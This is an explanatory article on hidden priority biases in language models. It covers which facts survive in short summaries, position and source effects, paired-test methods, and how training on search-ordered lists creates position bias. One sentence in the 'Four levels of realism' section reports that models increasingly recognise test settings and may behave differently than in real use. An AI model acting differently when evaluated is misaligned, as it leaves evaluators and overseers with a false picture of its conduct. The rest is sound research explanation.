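# Hidden biases in how language models prioritise information

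## What it means for a model to prioritise information

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. People use these models to summarise records, to answer questions from a set of documents, and to pick an article, a product or an applicant from a list. A summary is shorter than its source, and a model choosing from a list may have to pick only one item, so it has to give some information more weight than the rest. A *priority bias* is a systematic tendency to give information more weight for a reason that is not part of the task. The term does not imply that the tendency is wrong.

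An invented example shows why the weighting matters. A council's care record on a resident aged 82 contains twenty facts. A social worker has to decide whether the resident needs daily visits, and asks for a summary of five facts. One model produces this:

> Lives alone. Fell twice in the past month. Took the wrong tablets in March. Has lost five kilos since the spring. Often skips lunch.

Another produces this:

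> Lives alone. Walks indoors with a frame. Cooks simple meals. Sees a daughter every Sunday. Wants to stay at home.

A social worker who saw only the list of falls and lost weight would probably arrange the visits, while a colleague who saw only the list of meals and Sundays would probably leave things as they are. Yet every sentence in both summaries comes from the record. There are 15,504 ways to choose five facts out of twenty, and all of them are accurate. The setting is realistic. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) describes the rapid arrival of AI transcription tools in social work and warns of serious consequences if nobody properly reviews their output.

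The usual check on machine-written text looks for support in the source for each statement in the output. Both summaries pass, but as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, missing information leaves nothing in the output to inspect. An *omission* is something in the input that the output leaves out, such as the two falls missing from the summary about meals. A five-fact summary of this record must omit fifteen facts, so an omission is not a fault in itself. It becomes evidence of a priority bias when summaries repeatedly leave out the same kind of fact. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) makes a similar distinction for political text, separating inclusion bias, which concerns whose voices a summary contains, from the distortion of what speakers said.

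Omissions are also common. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians in San Diego tried a summary tool built into their hospital's record system and commented on 147 summaries. Missing information came up 46 times and invented or erroneous information 5 times. The tool ran on a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, so the counts are a poor guide to current models. The gap was narrower in a review of GPT-4's emergency-department summaries, cited in *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), which found omissions in 47% of summaries and invented statements in 42%. Omissions may also follow a pattern. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that AI-written notes most often left out patients' social and psychological circumstances, normal findings, and symptoms that patients reported.

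### Where the weighting enters

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, from which it learns patterns. To write a summary, the model estimates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the source and the words so far, and selects one. It then repeats the step. For a source X and a summary made of the pieces s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the probability of the whole summary is

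P(summary | X) = p(s₁ | X) × p(s₂ | X, s₁) × p(s₃ | X, s₁, s₂) × …

This procedure does not require the model to rank the twenty facts first. The summary mentions the falls if words about them become probable enough at some point. Those probabilities depend on the input and on what the model learned in training, which researchers call its parametric knowledge. Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore the input when it contradicts this knowledge.

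Information can be weighted before the model starts writing. Many products first run a search and give the model only the documents it returns. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) warns that a badly ranked passage at this stage can irreversibly bias the text that follows. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats the slant of the retrieved documents and the slant of the finished answer as separate quantities, and estimates for each model how strongly the first affects the second. A length limit can have a similar effect. The San Diego tool could handle 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), and one physician complained that only two notes fitted, so the model could not use facts from a third.

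A model also selects from the text it has received. Another physician found that the tool's summary left out a patient's work-up for a kidney transplant, which was in one of the notes it had summarised. *Salience* is the importance a model gives a piece of information, judged by whether the model keeps it when space is short. If the two falls appear in summaries of ten, five and three facts, their salience is high. The weight a model gives information can also depend on features other than its content. *Position bias* means giving information more or less weight because of where it appears in the input. For example, a model might include the falls if they are on page one of the record but omit them if they are on page nine. *Source preference* means favouring information or items because of the outlet, site or journal they are attributed to, when the content is equal. A model has a source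 preference if it picks a news story attributed to one newspaper over the identical story attributed to another.

Finally, *framing* is the tone, emphasis or scope with which the output presents the same facts. "Fell twice in the past month" and "has had the occasional fall" could describe the same two events, and a count of included facts would be the same for both. Scope can also change, as when "helped some patients under 70" becomes "helps patients".

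### A shift is not yet a fault

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) uses "bias" descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute. Whether the shift is unfair or mistaken is a normative question, and the answer depends on the task. A model that trusts a claim more when it comes from an established medical journal than from an unknown website has a source preference, but it may be right, because the journal's record of checking its articles is evidence about the claim. The same preference for established sources would be unhelpful to a user who asked for the cheapest hotel and got the most famous booking site.

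Researchers need a standard of comparison to tell whether a weighting is wrong. The cleanest is equal content. When two items have the same text, a consistent choice between them must come from the label or the position. Such a choice shows that the model has a preference, though the label may still carry real information. For summaries, researchers can compare the summary with the original text to check whether it has widened a claim or dropped a condition. For some tasks, the standard is an answer that anyone can calculate, such as the lowest price among rooms with breakfast.

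Experts can disagree about what belongs in a care record, even though their judgement is the obvious standard. Lin and colleagues train a detector on the choices doctors made when they summarised 5,000 past hospital stays. Even on the narrower question of whether a summary reflects a given sentence, two clinicians who independently labelled 300 sentences reached an agreement score of only 0.647, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kahl and colleagues add that emergency physicians and family doctors look for different things in the same patient's notes. A standard based on what an expert would include therefore needs to specify who will read the record and what decision it should support.

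### The paired test

Much of the evidence on priority bias comes from the *paired test*, in which researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in only one feature. They can then attribute a systematic difference in the output to that feature. For example, to test whether a model that screens loan applications gives weight to the applicant's postcode, they run it on two versions of an application that differ only in the postcode.

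It is hard to change only one feature of a text, because an edit can easily change another, often length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models judge pairs of news summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, but only about 57% after the researchers held all summaries to a fixed length budget.

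The researchers then run the loan model on both versions under the same instructions and record its decisions. One pair proves little, since a model may answer the same input differently on different runs, so they repeat this with, say, 1,000 applications. The model approves both versions of 600 and rejects both versions of 310, so those 910 pairs show no sign that the postcode matters. It approves only the version with postcode A in another 60 pairs, and only the version with postcode B in the last 30.

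If the postcode had no effect, flips in the two directions should be about equally common. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no decisions, squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum: (60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 10. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 0.16% of the time. The effect is modest, since approvals are only 3 percentage points more frequent with postcode A, but a test on enough pairs can detect a shift that small.

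When a model compares two items side by side, their order could also affect its choice. Swapping two summaries doesn't change which is better, but when Zarei and colleagues made their judges name a winner, the swap reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. *OSCAR* (2026) reports a more extreme case, a model judge that chose the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs. A tester who always listed outlet A first would conclude that this judge strongly preferred outlet A. Researchers avoid this error by showing every pair in both orders or randomising the order, so that position favours neither item on average.

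Balancing does not remove position bias, and a strong bias can hide a real preference. *OSCAR* calculates that a judge with a true sensitivity of 1 to differences between answers would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.528 if the analysis ignored position. A near-even result from a balanced test can therefore mean either that the model is indifferent to the items or that it chose mostly by position. Researchers can distinguish the two by estimating the effect of position separately.

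Testing many features also raises the risk of false findings. At the usual threshold, a test of a feature with no effect is "significant" 5% of the time. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) calculates that sixty such tests yield about three false findings. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For sixty tests, the threshold falls from 5% to about 0.083%, so the postcode result, at 0.16%, no longer passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits a first search through many candidates.

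*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) shows how much correcting for multiple comparisons can matter. The study made 720 paired comparisons to test whether assigning a model a sex, an ethnicity or a migrant status changed its exam scores. Five differences looked significant, and two remained after a Bonferroni correction within each group of personas. Reporting those five without the other 715 would have made them look like a discovery.

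### What a model states and what it chooses

Asking the model what it gives weight to would be easier, but its answer may not match its decisions. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show in their choices, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. A model asked whether a postcode should affect a loan may well say no, but the 90 flipped decisions are better evidence of what it gives weight to. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that the gap between models' answers and decisions is partly a product of training, which teaches them to state the unbiased answer while biased associations continue to drive their decisions.

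A model's choices also depend on how the questions are set up. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked values when asked about them with the rankings implied by their choices in written dilemmas. When every question forced a choice between two options, the two rankings for one large Llama model had a correlation of about 0.2, where 1 means identical order. Letting the model answer "equal" or "depends" when asked about its values raised the correlation to about 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because they seldom picked a side. A forced choice can therefore make indifference look like a preference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave choices a consequence by requiring models to begin the task they had picked, but it also had to subtract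 large position biases.

Many models also write an explanation before or with their answer. This *stated reasoning*, or chain of thought, may omit things that affected the decision. An *unstated factor*, which researchers also call an unverbalized bias, is a feature of the input that shifts the model's decisions but is not mentioned in its stated reasoning. In the loan example, the postcode is an unstated factor if the explanations for the flipped decisions mention debt and income but not the postcode. Finding an unstated factor requires both a paired test and a reading of the explanations, but it does not require a theory of whether the model concealed anything.

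### Four levels of realism

A test's *level of realism* is how close it comes to real use. The care record could appear at any of four levels:

| Level | What researchers would do with care records |
|---|---|
| Invented inputs | Make up the twenty facts and give them to a model |
| Real data outside a product | Run genuine records, with names removed, through a model on its own |
| A complete working system | Try out the council's summary tool, with its own search, instructions and limits |
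| Observation of a product in use | Study summaries on which social workers relied in live cases |

The San Diego evaluation tested a complete working system. Before launch, physicians used the hospital's own tool on recent patient records in a test environment. This revealed the limit of 8,192 tokens and the use of the same fixed instructions for emergency and family doctors, neither of which would have shown up in a test with twenty invented facts in a short prompt.

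More realistic studies give researchers less control. With invented inputs, researchers can write two records that differ in a single word. In live use, no two residents differ in only one feature, so a difference between their summaries may come from the residents rather than the model. A higher level therefore gives better evidence of what happens in practice, but often worse evidence of why. Results from controlled tests also don't automatically carry over to live use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards, and adds that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment. A model that recognises an invented care record as a test might summarise it differently from a real one.

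## Which facts survive when a summary gets shorter

Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) measured salience by whether each fact survives as a summary gets shorter. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, they asked models to summarise the same documents in up to 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, on the premise that a model with less space drops the least important information first. The order in which information disappears gives a ranking without the researchers having to ask the model for one.

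### How the test works

Facts are hard to compare across documents, because one clinical trial may concern migraine and another knee surgery. The researchers therefore tracked questions that many documents of the same type answer, such as which condition a trial treated. GPT-4o read summaries of different lengths and wrote questions that the summaries answered. A clustering program then grouped questions with the same meaning, and the researchers merged overlapping groups by hand. One question represented each group.

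Next, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each question from the full document and split the answer into claims, each stating a single fact. Finally, a fact-checking model called MiniCheck compared every claim with every summary and decided whether the summary supported it. The *answerability* of a question is the share of its claims that the summary supports. For a question t with a set of claims Aₜ, and a summary s, it is

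f(t, s) = (1 ÷ |Aₜ|) × Σ e(a, s)

Here |Aₜ| is the number of claims, and the sum runs over every claim a in the set. The term e(a, s) is 1 if the summary s supports claim a and 0 otherwise.

Take an invented trial of a migraine drug. The full text yields two claims about the condition: the patients had migraine, and they were adults. It yields five about the main outcome: migraine days per month fell with the drug, the fall was 4.1 days, the fall with placebo was 2.3 days, the difference was statistically significant, and the benefit lasted six months. Four more concern the design, which was randomised, placebo-controlled, double-blind and spread over 12 hospitals. With a limit of ten words, a model writes:

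> A new drug reduced monthly migraine days in adults.

With a limit of twenty, it writes:

> In a randomised trial, a new drug reduced adults' monthly migraine days by 4.1, against 2.3 with placebo.

The ten-word version supports one of the five outcome claims, so the answerability of that question is 0.2. The twenty-word version supports three, which gives 0.6. Adding an equally invented 100-word summary produces this table:

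| Question (invented numbers) | 10 words | 20 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| What condition did the trial treat? | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| What was the main outcome? | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| What was the study design? | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Trienes and colleagues call such a table a *content salience map*. To describe a whole type of document, they average each cell over only the documents that answer its question, so a trial report that doesn't mention side effects does not lower the score for side effects.

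The questions come from summaries that models wrote. If models leave some kind of information out of every summary, even at 200 words, no question covers it and the map has no row for it.

### What the models kept

The study tested 13 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, all from 2024 or earlier, so its figures are dated. The models summarised 200 abstracts of randomised clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. The researchers chose unusual tasks because models would have seen few ready-made summaries of such texts in training. Each model wrote five summaries of each document at each length.

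For the clinical trials, the study's focus and the condition treated scored high even in 10-word summaries. Study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Someone who reads only the shortest summary therefore learns what a trial was about but little that would help them judge how far to trust it. How often a topic came up across the abstracts did not explain why some topics appeared in shorter summaries than others. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts consistently covered them.

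When a model summarised the same document again, it mostly chose the same claims. The agreement score between runs, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.80 for the trials and 0.75 for the other texts. Different models also had broadly compatible priorities. Models from one family did not consistently agree more with each other than with models from other families, but newer and larger models agreed more closely with GPT-4o-mini. A second summary, even from a different model, is therefore a poor way to find out what the first summary left out.

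The premise also requires longer summaries to keep what the shorter ones contained. Trienes and colleagues checked this by counting the claims that appeared at one length and then at every greater length. All the models did substantially better than a baseline that summarised at random, and stronger models did best. The researchers warn that the method may be less reliable for weaker models such as Llama 2 and OLMo, which could not follow length instructions.

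### Asking a model for its ranking

The researchers also asked the models to rate each question on the list from 1 to 5 for inclusion in a summary, repeating the request five times with the questions shuffled. GPT-4o's ratings were fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between runs, while the correlation for OLMo was only 0.20.

Even stable ratings poorly predicted what a model's summaries kept. The correlation between the two averaged 0.33. GPT-4o-mini had the highest, at 0.56, and GPT-4o had 0.50. In one example from the trials, statistical results were rated 4.0 out of 5 but scored the equivalent of 2.5 in the summaries.

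GPT-4o's ratings were also closer to those of human experts (0.53) than its summaries were (0.25), another case of stated preferences differing from revealed ones. A hospital could ask such a model what belongs in a summary, get a sensible list, and then receive summaries that don't follow it.

### Does a weak match with experts show a fault?

Eighteen experts rated the same questions on the same scale: three physicians for the trials, and five researchers or graduate students for each of the other types. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.24 with what the models' summaries kept. Random summaries reached 0.22, so judging by the average alone, the models barely seem to reflect expert priorities.

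But the experts also disagreed with each other, which limits how well any single ranking can match them. The results differ by type of text. The ranges below cover the models whose individual scores the paper lists, six for most types and four for meetings.

| Texts | Experts with each other | Models' summaries with experts | Random summaries with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.16 |
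| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.24–0.34 | 0.31 |
| Related-work sections | 0.26 | 0.23–0.26 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics discussions | 0.16 | 0.25–0.31 | 0.11 |

On meetings, these four models matched the experts almost as well as the experts matched each other, although the paper's overall average for meetings is only 0.31. On astrophysics, the models agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. When asked whether a summary should give a study's broader context, two astrophysicists chose the lowest rating and another chose 4 out of 5. The task has no agreed answer, so a low correlation on astrophysics is weak evidence of a fault in the model.

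The clinical trials are more worrying. The physicians agreed moderately well with each other, but the models agreed with them less well, and no better than random summaries did. All three physicians gave statistical results the top rating, yet these were among the details that short summaries dropped. The physicians rated a study's implications and recommendations at only 2.0, while the same topic scored 4.6 in the models' summaries. One physician commented that drawing such conclusions was the reader's job. This looks like a real mismatch with what the readers wanted, though three physicians are a small sample.

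The comparison is also uneven because the experts rated questions in the abstract, with one example answer each, while the models had to write summaries. An expert limited to ten words might leave out the statistics too. Trienes and colleagues say the ratings are not a gold standard.

### Comparing choices with choices

Other studies avoid this problem by using what people kept in their own summaries. *Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026) traces one such approach to work from 2004, which prioritised statements that appear in several people's summaries of the same text. This approach accounts for disagreement, since a statement that four out of five people include counts for more than a statement that only one includes.

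In medicine, the detector built by Lin and colleagues learns from what doctors wrote in past summaries. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays, then showed two clinicians the detector's ten most likely omissions from each summary and ten from a rival system in which GPT-5-mini judged importance. Doctors' past choices were a better guide to what was missing than the model's explicit judgement. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the detector's ten omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 of the rival's.

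In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) used highlights from users of Glasp, the company they work for. They took 120 web documents, each highlighted by at least 12 people, asked GPT-5.4 to rank the sentences by importance, and kept the top fifth. Readers tend to highlight early sentences and long ones, so the researchers compared each popular sentence with less popular ones of similar length and position in the same document. GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the popular sentences and 19.9% of the comparison sentences.

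For comparison with that gap, the researchers scored individual readers the same way. On the 92 documents where this was possible, one reader's highlights produced a gap of 0.182, GPT-5.4's ranking 0.184 and Claude Opus 5's ranking 0.230. By this measure, a 2026 model predicts what a group of readers will highlight about as well as one member of the group does.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe call the apparent conflict with the 2025 results unresolved. Ordinary web pages may be easier to agree on than astrophysics. The wording of the request also matters, since asking which sentences were important to keep gave a gap of 0.158, while asking which ones a typical reader would highlight gave only 0.074. The results may also differ because ranking sentences on request is closer to the rating task than to writing a summary, and GPT-4o's ratings had already matched experts better than its summaries did.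 The newer result therefore does not show that GPT-5.4 would keep the same sentences in a summary.

### Other reasons a fact may disappear

A model may drop the same fact every time because the fact takes many words to state, rather than because it is unimportant. "Adults with migraine" is three words, while an adequate account of a trial's design and significance test might take fifteen, too many for a ten-word summary. The order in which facts disappear therefore reflects their length as well as their importance.

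Position can have a similar effect. In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) found that older models drew heavily on the beginning and end of their input. The topic of a trial usually comes at the start of its abstract. Newer models still differ from people in which parts they emphasise. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They matched each sentence to the chapters it described and found that the models emphasised the ends of the books more than the human writers did.

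In *What Matters to an LLM?*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a ranking of importance inside the models. They collected 274,330 summaries of news stories, chats and French call-centre conversations from seven models, at ten lengths from 10 to 100 words. They scored each word by how many of a model's ten summaries of a text contained it. Names and central events scored highest. The models' rankings resembled each other and differed sharply from those of older methods such as counting word frequency. Rankings from human summaries fell in between. Unlike in the 2025 study, models from the same family tended to have more similar rankings. That could partly reflect shared vocabulary, because this study counted words rather than claims.

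The researchers then trained small networks to predict the scores from a model's internal values as it processes the document. The networks predicted the highest-ranked words best from the model's middle-to-late layers, and clearly better than from a copy with random weights. The model seems to form something like a ranking of the facts, even though writing a summary word by word does not require one. The evidence is a correlation, and Zhou and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether altering these values changes the summaries.

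### Short answers from models of 2025 and 2026

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) applied the length test without a source document, so position in the text could not explain what survived. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Kimi K3, answered 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. The researchers checked the answers against 243 pro and con arguments written by a professional debater. An argument was "core" for a model if it appeared in at least half of the model's answers at every word limit from 50 to 200. Only 13% to 22% of the arguments qualified, depending on the model.

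For all eight models, the arguments that survived best leaned socially libertarian and economically left. The social lean averaged 0.30, compared with the 0.04 expected if every argument were treated equally. The economic lean averaged 0.18, compared with an expected 0.06, but is based on only nine of the topics. The study did not assess whether the favoured arguments were better, so it does not show that this consistent shift in emphasis is mistaken.

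It also showed that models can compress text by different amounts under the same length limit. When asked for no more than 200 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 190 on average and Grok 4 wrote 107. Models can also be briefer than people without being asked to. In *Gavel* (2026), a test on legal cases, all the models wrote much shorter summaries of the longest cases than humans did, and overall they were more likely to omit key information than to invent it.

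Testing whether short answers lose facts that people need requires marking those facts in advance. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, did this for 100 everyday questions, such as where to put a portable generator during a storm when the house has an attached garage. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the scenarios, each with two or three critical facts, and a second model checked them. Cahyono, who is not an expert in the subjects, reviewed the final set. A paired test compared the assistant's answers with and without an extra line in its stored notes saying that the user prefers short, simple answers.

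| Model | Answers missing a critical fact, without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Across the models and several kinds of stored note about the user, answers written with a note missed a critical fact 14 percentage points more often than answers written without one. Most of the difference came from length, as it fell to 3 points when the answers were equally long. But lack of space was not always the reason for an omission. One 23-word answer about the generator said that it should stand at least 20 feet from the house but did not mention carbon monoxide.

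Cahyono did not test human readers, so the harm is uncertain. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and stated a plan based on the answer, between 20% and 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed in every condition. A capable model can fill gaps in the answer from its own knowledge, but a person who has a generator and doesn't know the danger cannot.

Cahyono tested two remedies under stronger pressure, with notes that described an anxious user who liked brevity and a question that ended with a request to keep it simple. An instruction never to leave out information that would change a decision, and to flag missing details, cut DeepSeek's rate of incomplete answers from 47% to 31%. The rate fell to 19% when the model first listed one to three must-know points without seeing the user's profile, then wrote a short answer that had to include them. Listing the points first worked better than the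 instruction for four of the five models, but none of the five returned to the rate it had without the notes. With the instruction alone, GPT-6 Luna flagged more of its omissions but left out critical facts just as often.

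## How the order and language of documents change the answer

A model that receives several search results has to find the right one or reconcile those that disagree. If it weighed them only by content, their order would not change its answer.

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) tested models of the time by placing one document containing the answer among others that lacked it. Models used the document best when it was at the start or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle, so the graph of accuracy against position was U-shaped. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper had mostly found a preference for text near the end of the input. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) put the drop in the middle at more than 20 percentage points for GPT-3.5. Other models had differently shaped curves. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found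 that models generally favoured text nearest the end. With long inputs, they often did better when the fact they needed was in the middle than at the start.

### Moving one document through ten positions

Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026), in *Mixing Matters*, used a paired test to measure the two ends of the curve separately. Each of their 800 questions came with one document that contained the answer and nine distractors, documents that did not. For each question they wrote ten prompts, identical except that the answer document came first in one, second in the next, and so on to tenth. They then calculated two differences:

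Primacy = accuracy at the start − accuracy in the middle

Recency = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle

Two more prompts per question showed how much the document helped. One omitted the document to measure how often the model could answer from its training or by guessing. The other included the document without any others.

The study compared transformers, the design behind most well-known language models, with state-space models. A transformer can use any earlier word directly, whereas a state-space model uses a running summary of the earlier text.

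| Model | Primacy (points) | Recency (points) | Accuracy without the document | Accuracy with only the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Pythia 2.8B) | +5.2 | +7.5 | 9.1% | 64.0% |
| State-space (Mamba 2.8B) | −0.1 | +7.7 | 11.5% | 61.5% |
| State-space (Mamba-2 2.7B) | −1.8 | +10.5 | 12.8% | 61.9% |

All three models did better with the document at the end than in the middle, but only the transformer also did better with it at the start. To test how much this depended on the particular questions, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples from the 800 questions, keeping all ten answers to each question together and recalculating the differences each time. In 95% of the samples, the transformer did between 3.2 and 7.2 points better with the document at the start than in the middle. This effect is real but modest, since including the document at all improved performance by about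 55 points.

Small changes to the prompt mattered as much as the design of the model. On 200 of the questions, a state-space model had no primacy until the researchers put the question both before and after the documents, which raised it to 10.3 points. A different template cut the transformer's primacy from 7.0 points to 0.5. A position curve therefore describes a model with a particular prompt, so developers can't assume that a published curve applies to their own product. The models in the main comparison are also small by current standards. Behera and colleagues call the results exploratory and have not yet tested them on the 1,855 questions they set aside for confirmation.

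### A larger effect, and a subtler one

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost at the End*, found a much larger effect with harder distractors. Their models answered questions about pictures using ten passages from a collection based on Wikipedia. Nine of the passages were wrong ones that a strong search system had ranked among its top 50 results. The researchers put the right passage first, in the middle or last, and left everything else unchanged. These are the results for 496 questions and three sizes of the same model:

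| Model | Right passage first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 40.7% | 26.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% | 32.3% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 47.8% | 40.5% | 37.3% |

Accuracy fell as the right passage moved later and did not recover at the end, so the curve slopes downward instead of forming a U. Across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions, accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher with the right passage first than with it last. Removing the picture did not shrink the gap, which suggests that it comes from how these models read text. The largest model was less affected, mainly because it made better use of passages in later positions.

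As the right passage moved from first to last, the rate at which the 32B model took its answer from a wrong passage rose from 20.8% to 41.8%. The wrong passage was typically one that the search system had ranked first or second. These errors could easily mislead a user because the source looks relevant. For 142 of the 496 questions, the search had not found a right passage, so the researchers inserted one. Leaving those questions out did not change the pattern.

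In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) tested a task in which every document should count, whereas in both earlier studies one document was right and the rest were useless. Ma sorted 120 American news articles about abortion by whether they supported abortion rights, opposed them or were neutral, and grouped them into 40 sets of three with similar lengths. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote a neutral overview of each set, once for each of the six possible orders.

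The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. On BERTScore, a measure that matches the words of two texts by meaning, an article scored between 0.021 and 0.038 higher when it came first than when it came second or third. Scores for second and third place did not differ reliably. Position accounted for about 4% to 7% of the variation in the scores. Two other measures, one of shared wording and one of factual support, showed no reliable effect of position.

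The study is weak evidence of a political slant, because Ma did not count which side's arguments appeared in the overviews. A small bias towards the first article could still matter in a product that always puts the same kind of source first. The bias would cancel out over many random orders, which is why tests of AI agents that choose from search results rotate the results.

### Where the pattern comes from

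One explanation is that models learn the pattern from the tasks they train on. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a second paper called *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on two memory tasks from psychology, each starting with a list of 64 random nouns. In the first task, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In the second, it had to repeat only the last one to seven nouns.

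Models trained on the first task recalled almost the whole list but tended to start from the beginning. Those trained on the second favoured the end. When the researchers trained GPT-2 models on both tasks, recall of the full list became U-shaped. A larger Llama model still recalled nearly every noun, but it now started from either end of the list. Ordinary training text probably requires both kinds of recall, since the next word usually depends on the last few words but sometimes on something much earlier.

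The second task explains the preference for the end, but nothing in the first task favoured the start. Salvatore and colleagues attribute the preference for the start to the models' design. A transformer that writes text processes each word using only the words before it, a restriction called causal masking. Words near the start can therefore affect the processing of much more of the text than words near the end. A recurrent network, which also reads from left to right, developed the same preference. T5, whose encoder can use the words on both sides, did not.

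Many transformers also develop *attention sinks*, early tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention even when they carry little meaning. Disrupting these sinks removed the preference for the start and worsened recall of the full list, but did not change recall of the last few nouns. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though it comes from models that had learned only to repeat lists.

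Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, looked for effects of word position inside four models trained on ordinary text, including GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B. They slid a ten-word window along each text, one word at a time, so that every word they analysed appeared once in each of the ten positions. A model processes its input in a series of layers, and for each layer they estimated how much each position contributed to predicting the next word.

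The last two positions accounted for roughly 30% to 40% of the total in the early layers, compared with the 20% expected if all positions mattered equally. Their share grew with depth until the final layer relied almost entirely on the last word. The first positions had a smaller advantage, which peaked in the early layers and then shrank. Scrambling the words barely changed these patterns, so they come more from the model than from the text.

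The concentration in the final layer is partly by design, because the model's prediction is read from the last position. Earlier layers may have copied information from other words into that position, so the measurement does not show that those words had no effect on the prediction. Results from ten words also may not apply to ten documents. With windows of 50 words, however, the middle became noticeably weaker, as it does in the document tests.

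### What a model learns from search order

Developers often train models further on examples made of a question and a list of search results. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, show how the order of those lists can teach position bias. They start from a model that has learned as much as possible from its training examples. The weight r(j) that it gives to the document in position j, meaning the probability that this document holds the answer, follows from Bayes' rule:

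log r(j) = log π(j) + log [F₁(x) ÷ F₀,ⱼ(x)] + c

Here π(j) is how often the answer was in position j during training, and x is the document now in that position. F₁(x) is the probability that an answer document would look like x, and F₀,ⱼ(x) is the probability that a distractor in position j would. The last term, c, is the same for every position.

Suppose that 80% of answer documents mention every name in the question, compared with 40% of distractors in first position and 10% of those in last. The distractors differ because search engines put the most plausible results at the top. Mentioning every name is then 80 ÷ 40 = 2 times as common among answers as among distractors in first position, and 80 ÷ 10 = 8 times as common in last. A model trained on such lists learns to give the same document four times the odds of being the answer when it comes last rather than first. If developers shuffle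 the distractors and put the answer in every position equally often, position carries no information about which document is the answer, so training doesn't reward the model for using it.

Ma, Wang and colleagues tested the prediction by training Vicuna-7B, a model from 2023, on the same questions with the documents arranged in different orders. Training on lists in search order shifted the model's accuracy towards answers near the end of the input, and reversing the distractors shifted it back. The shift was strongest when the answer always came late in the training lists. Developers who build training examples from search results would naturally keep the search order, so they could introduce this bias without noticing.

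The same reasoning suggests a correction. The researchers shuffled the documents and trained the model to give the answer it had given when it saw the answer document alone. For Vicuna-7B this took 2,287 examples and 51 minutes on one graphics processor. These are its results on 735 held-out questions with 20 documents each:

| Position of the answer document | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
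| Before | 58.0% | 49.1% | 46.7% | 48.2% | 58.0% |
| After | 55.1% | 57.0% | 61.1% | 64.5% | 65.7% |

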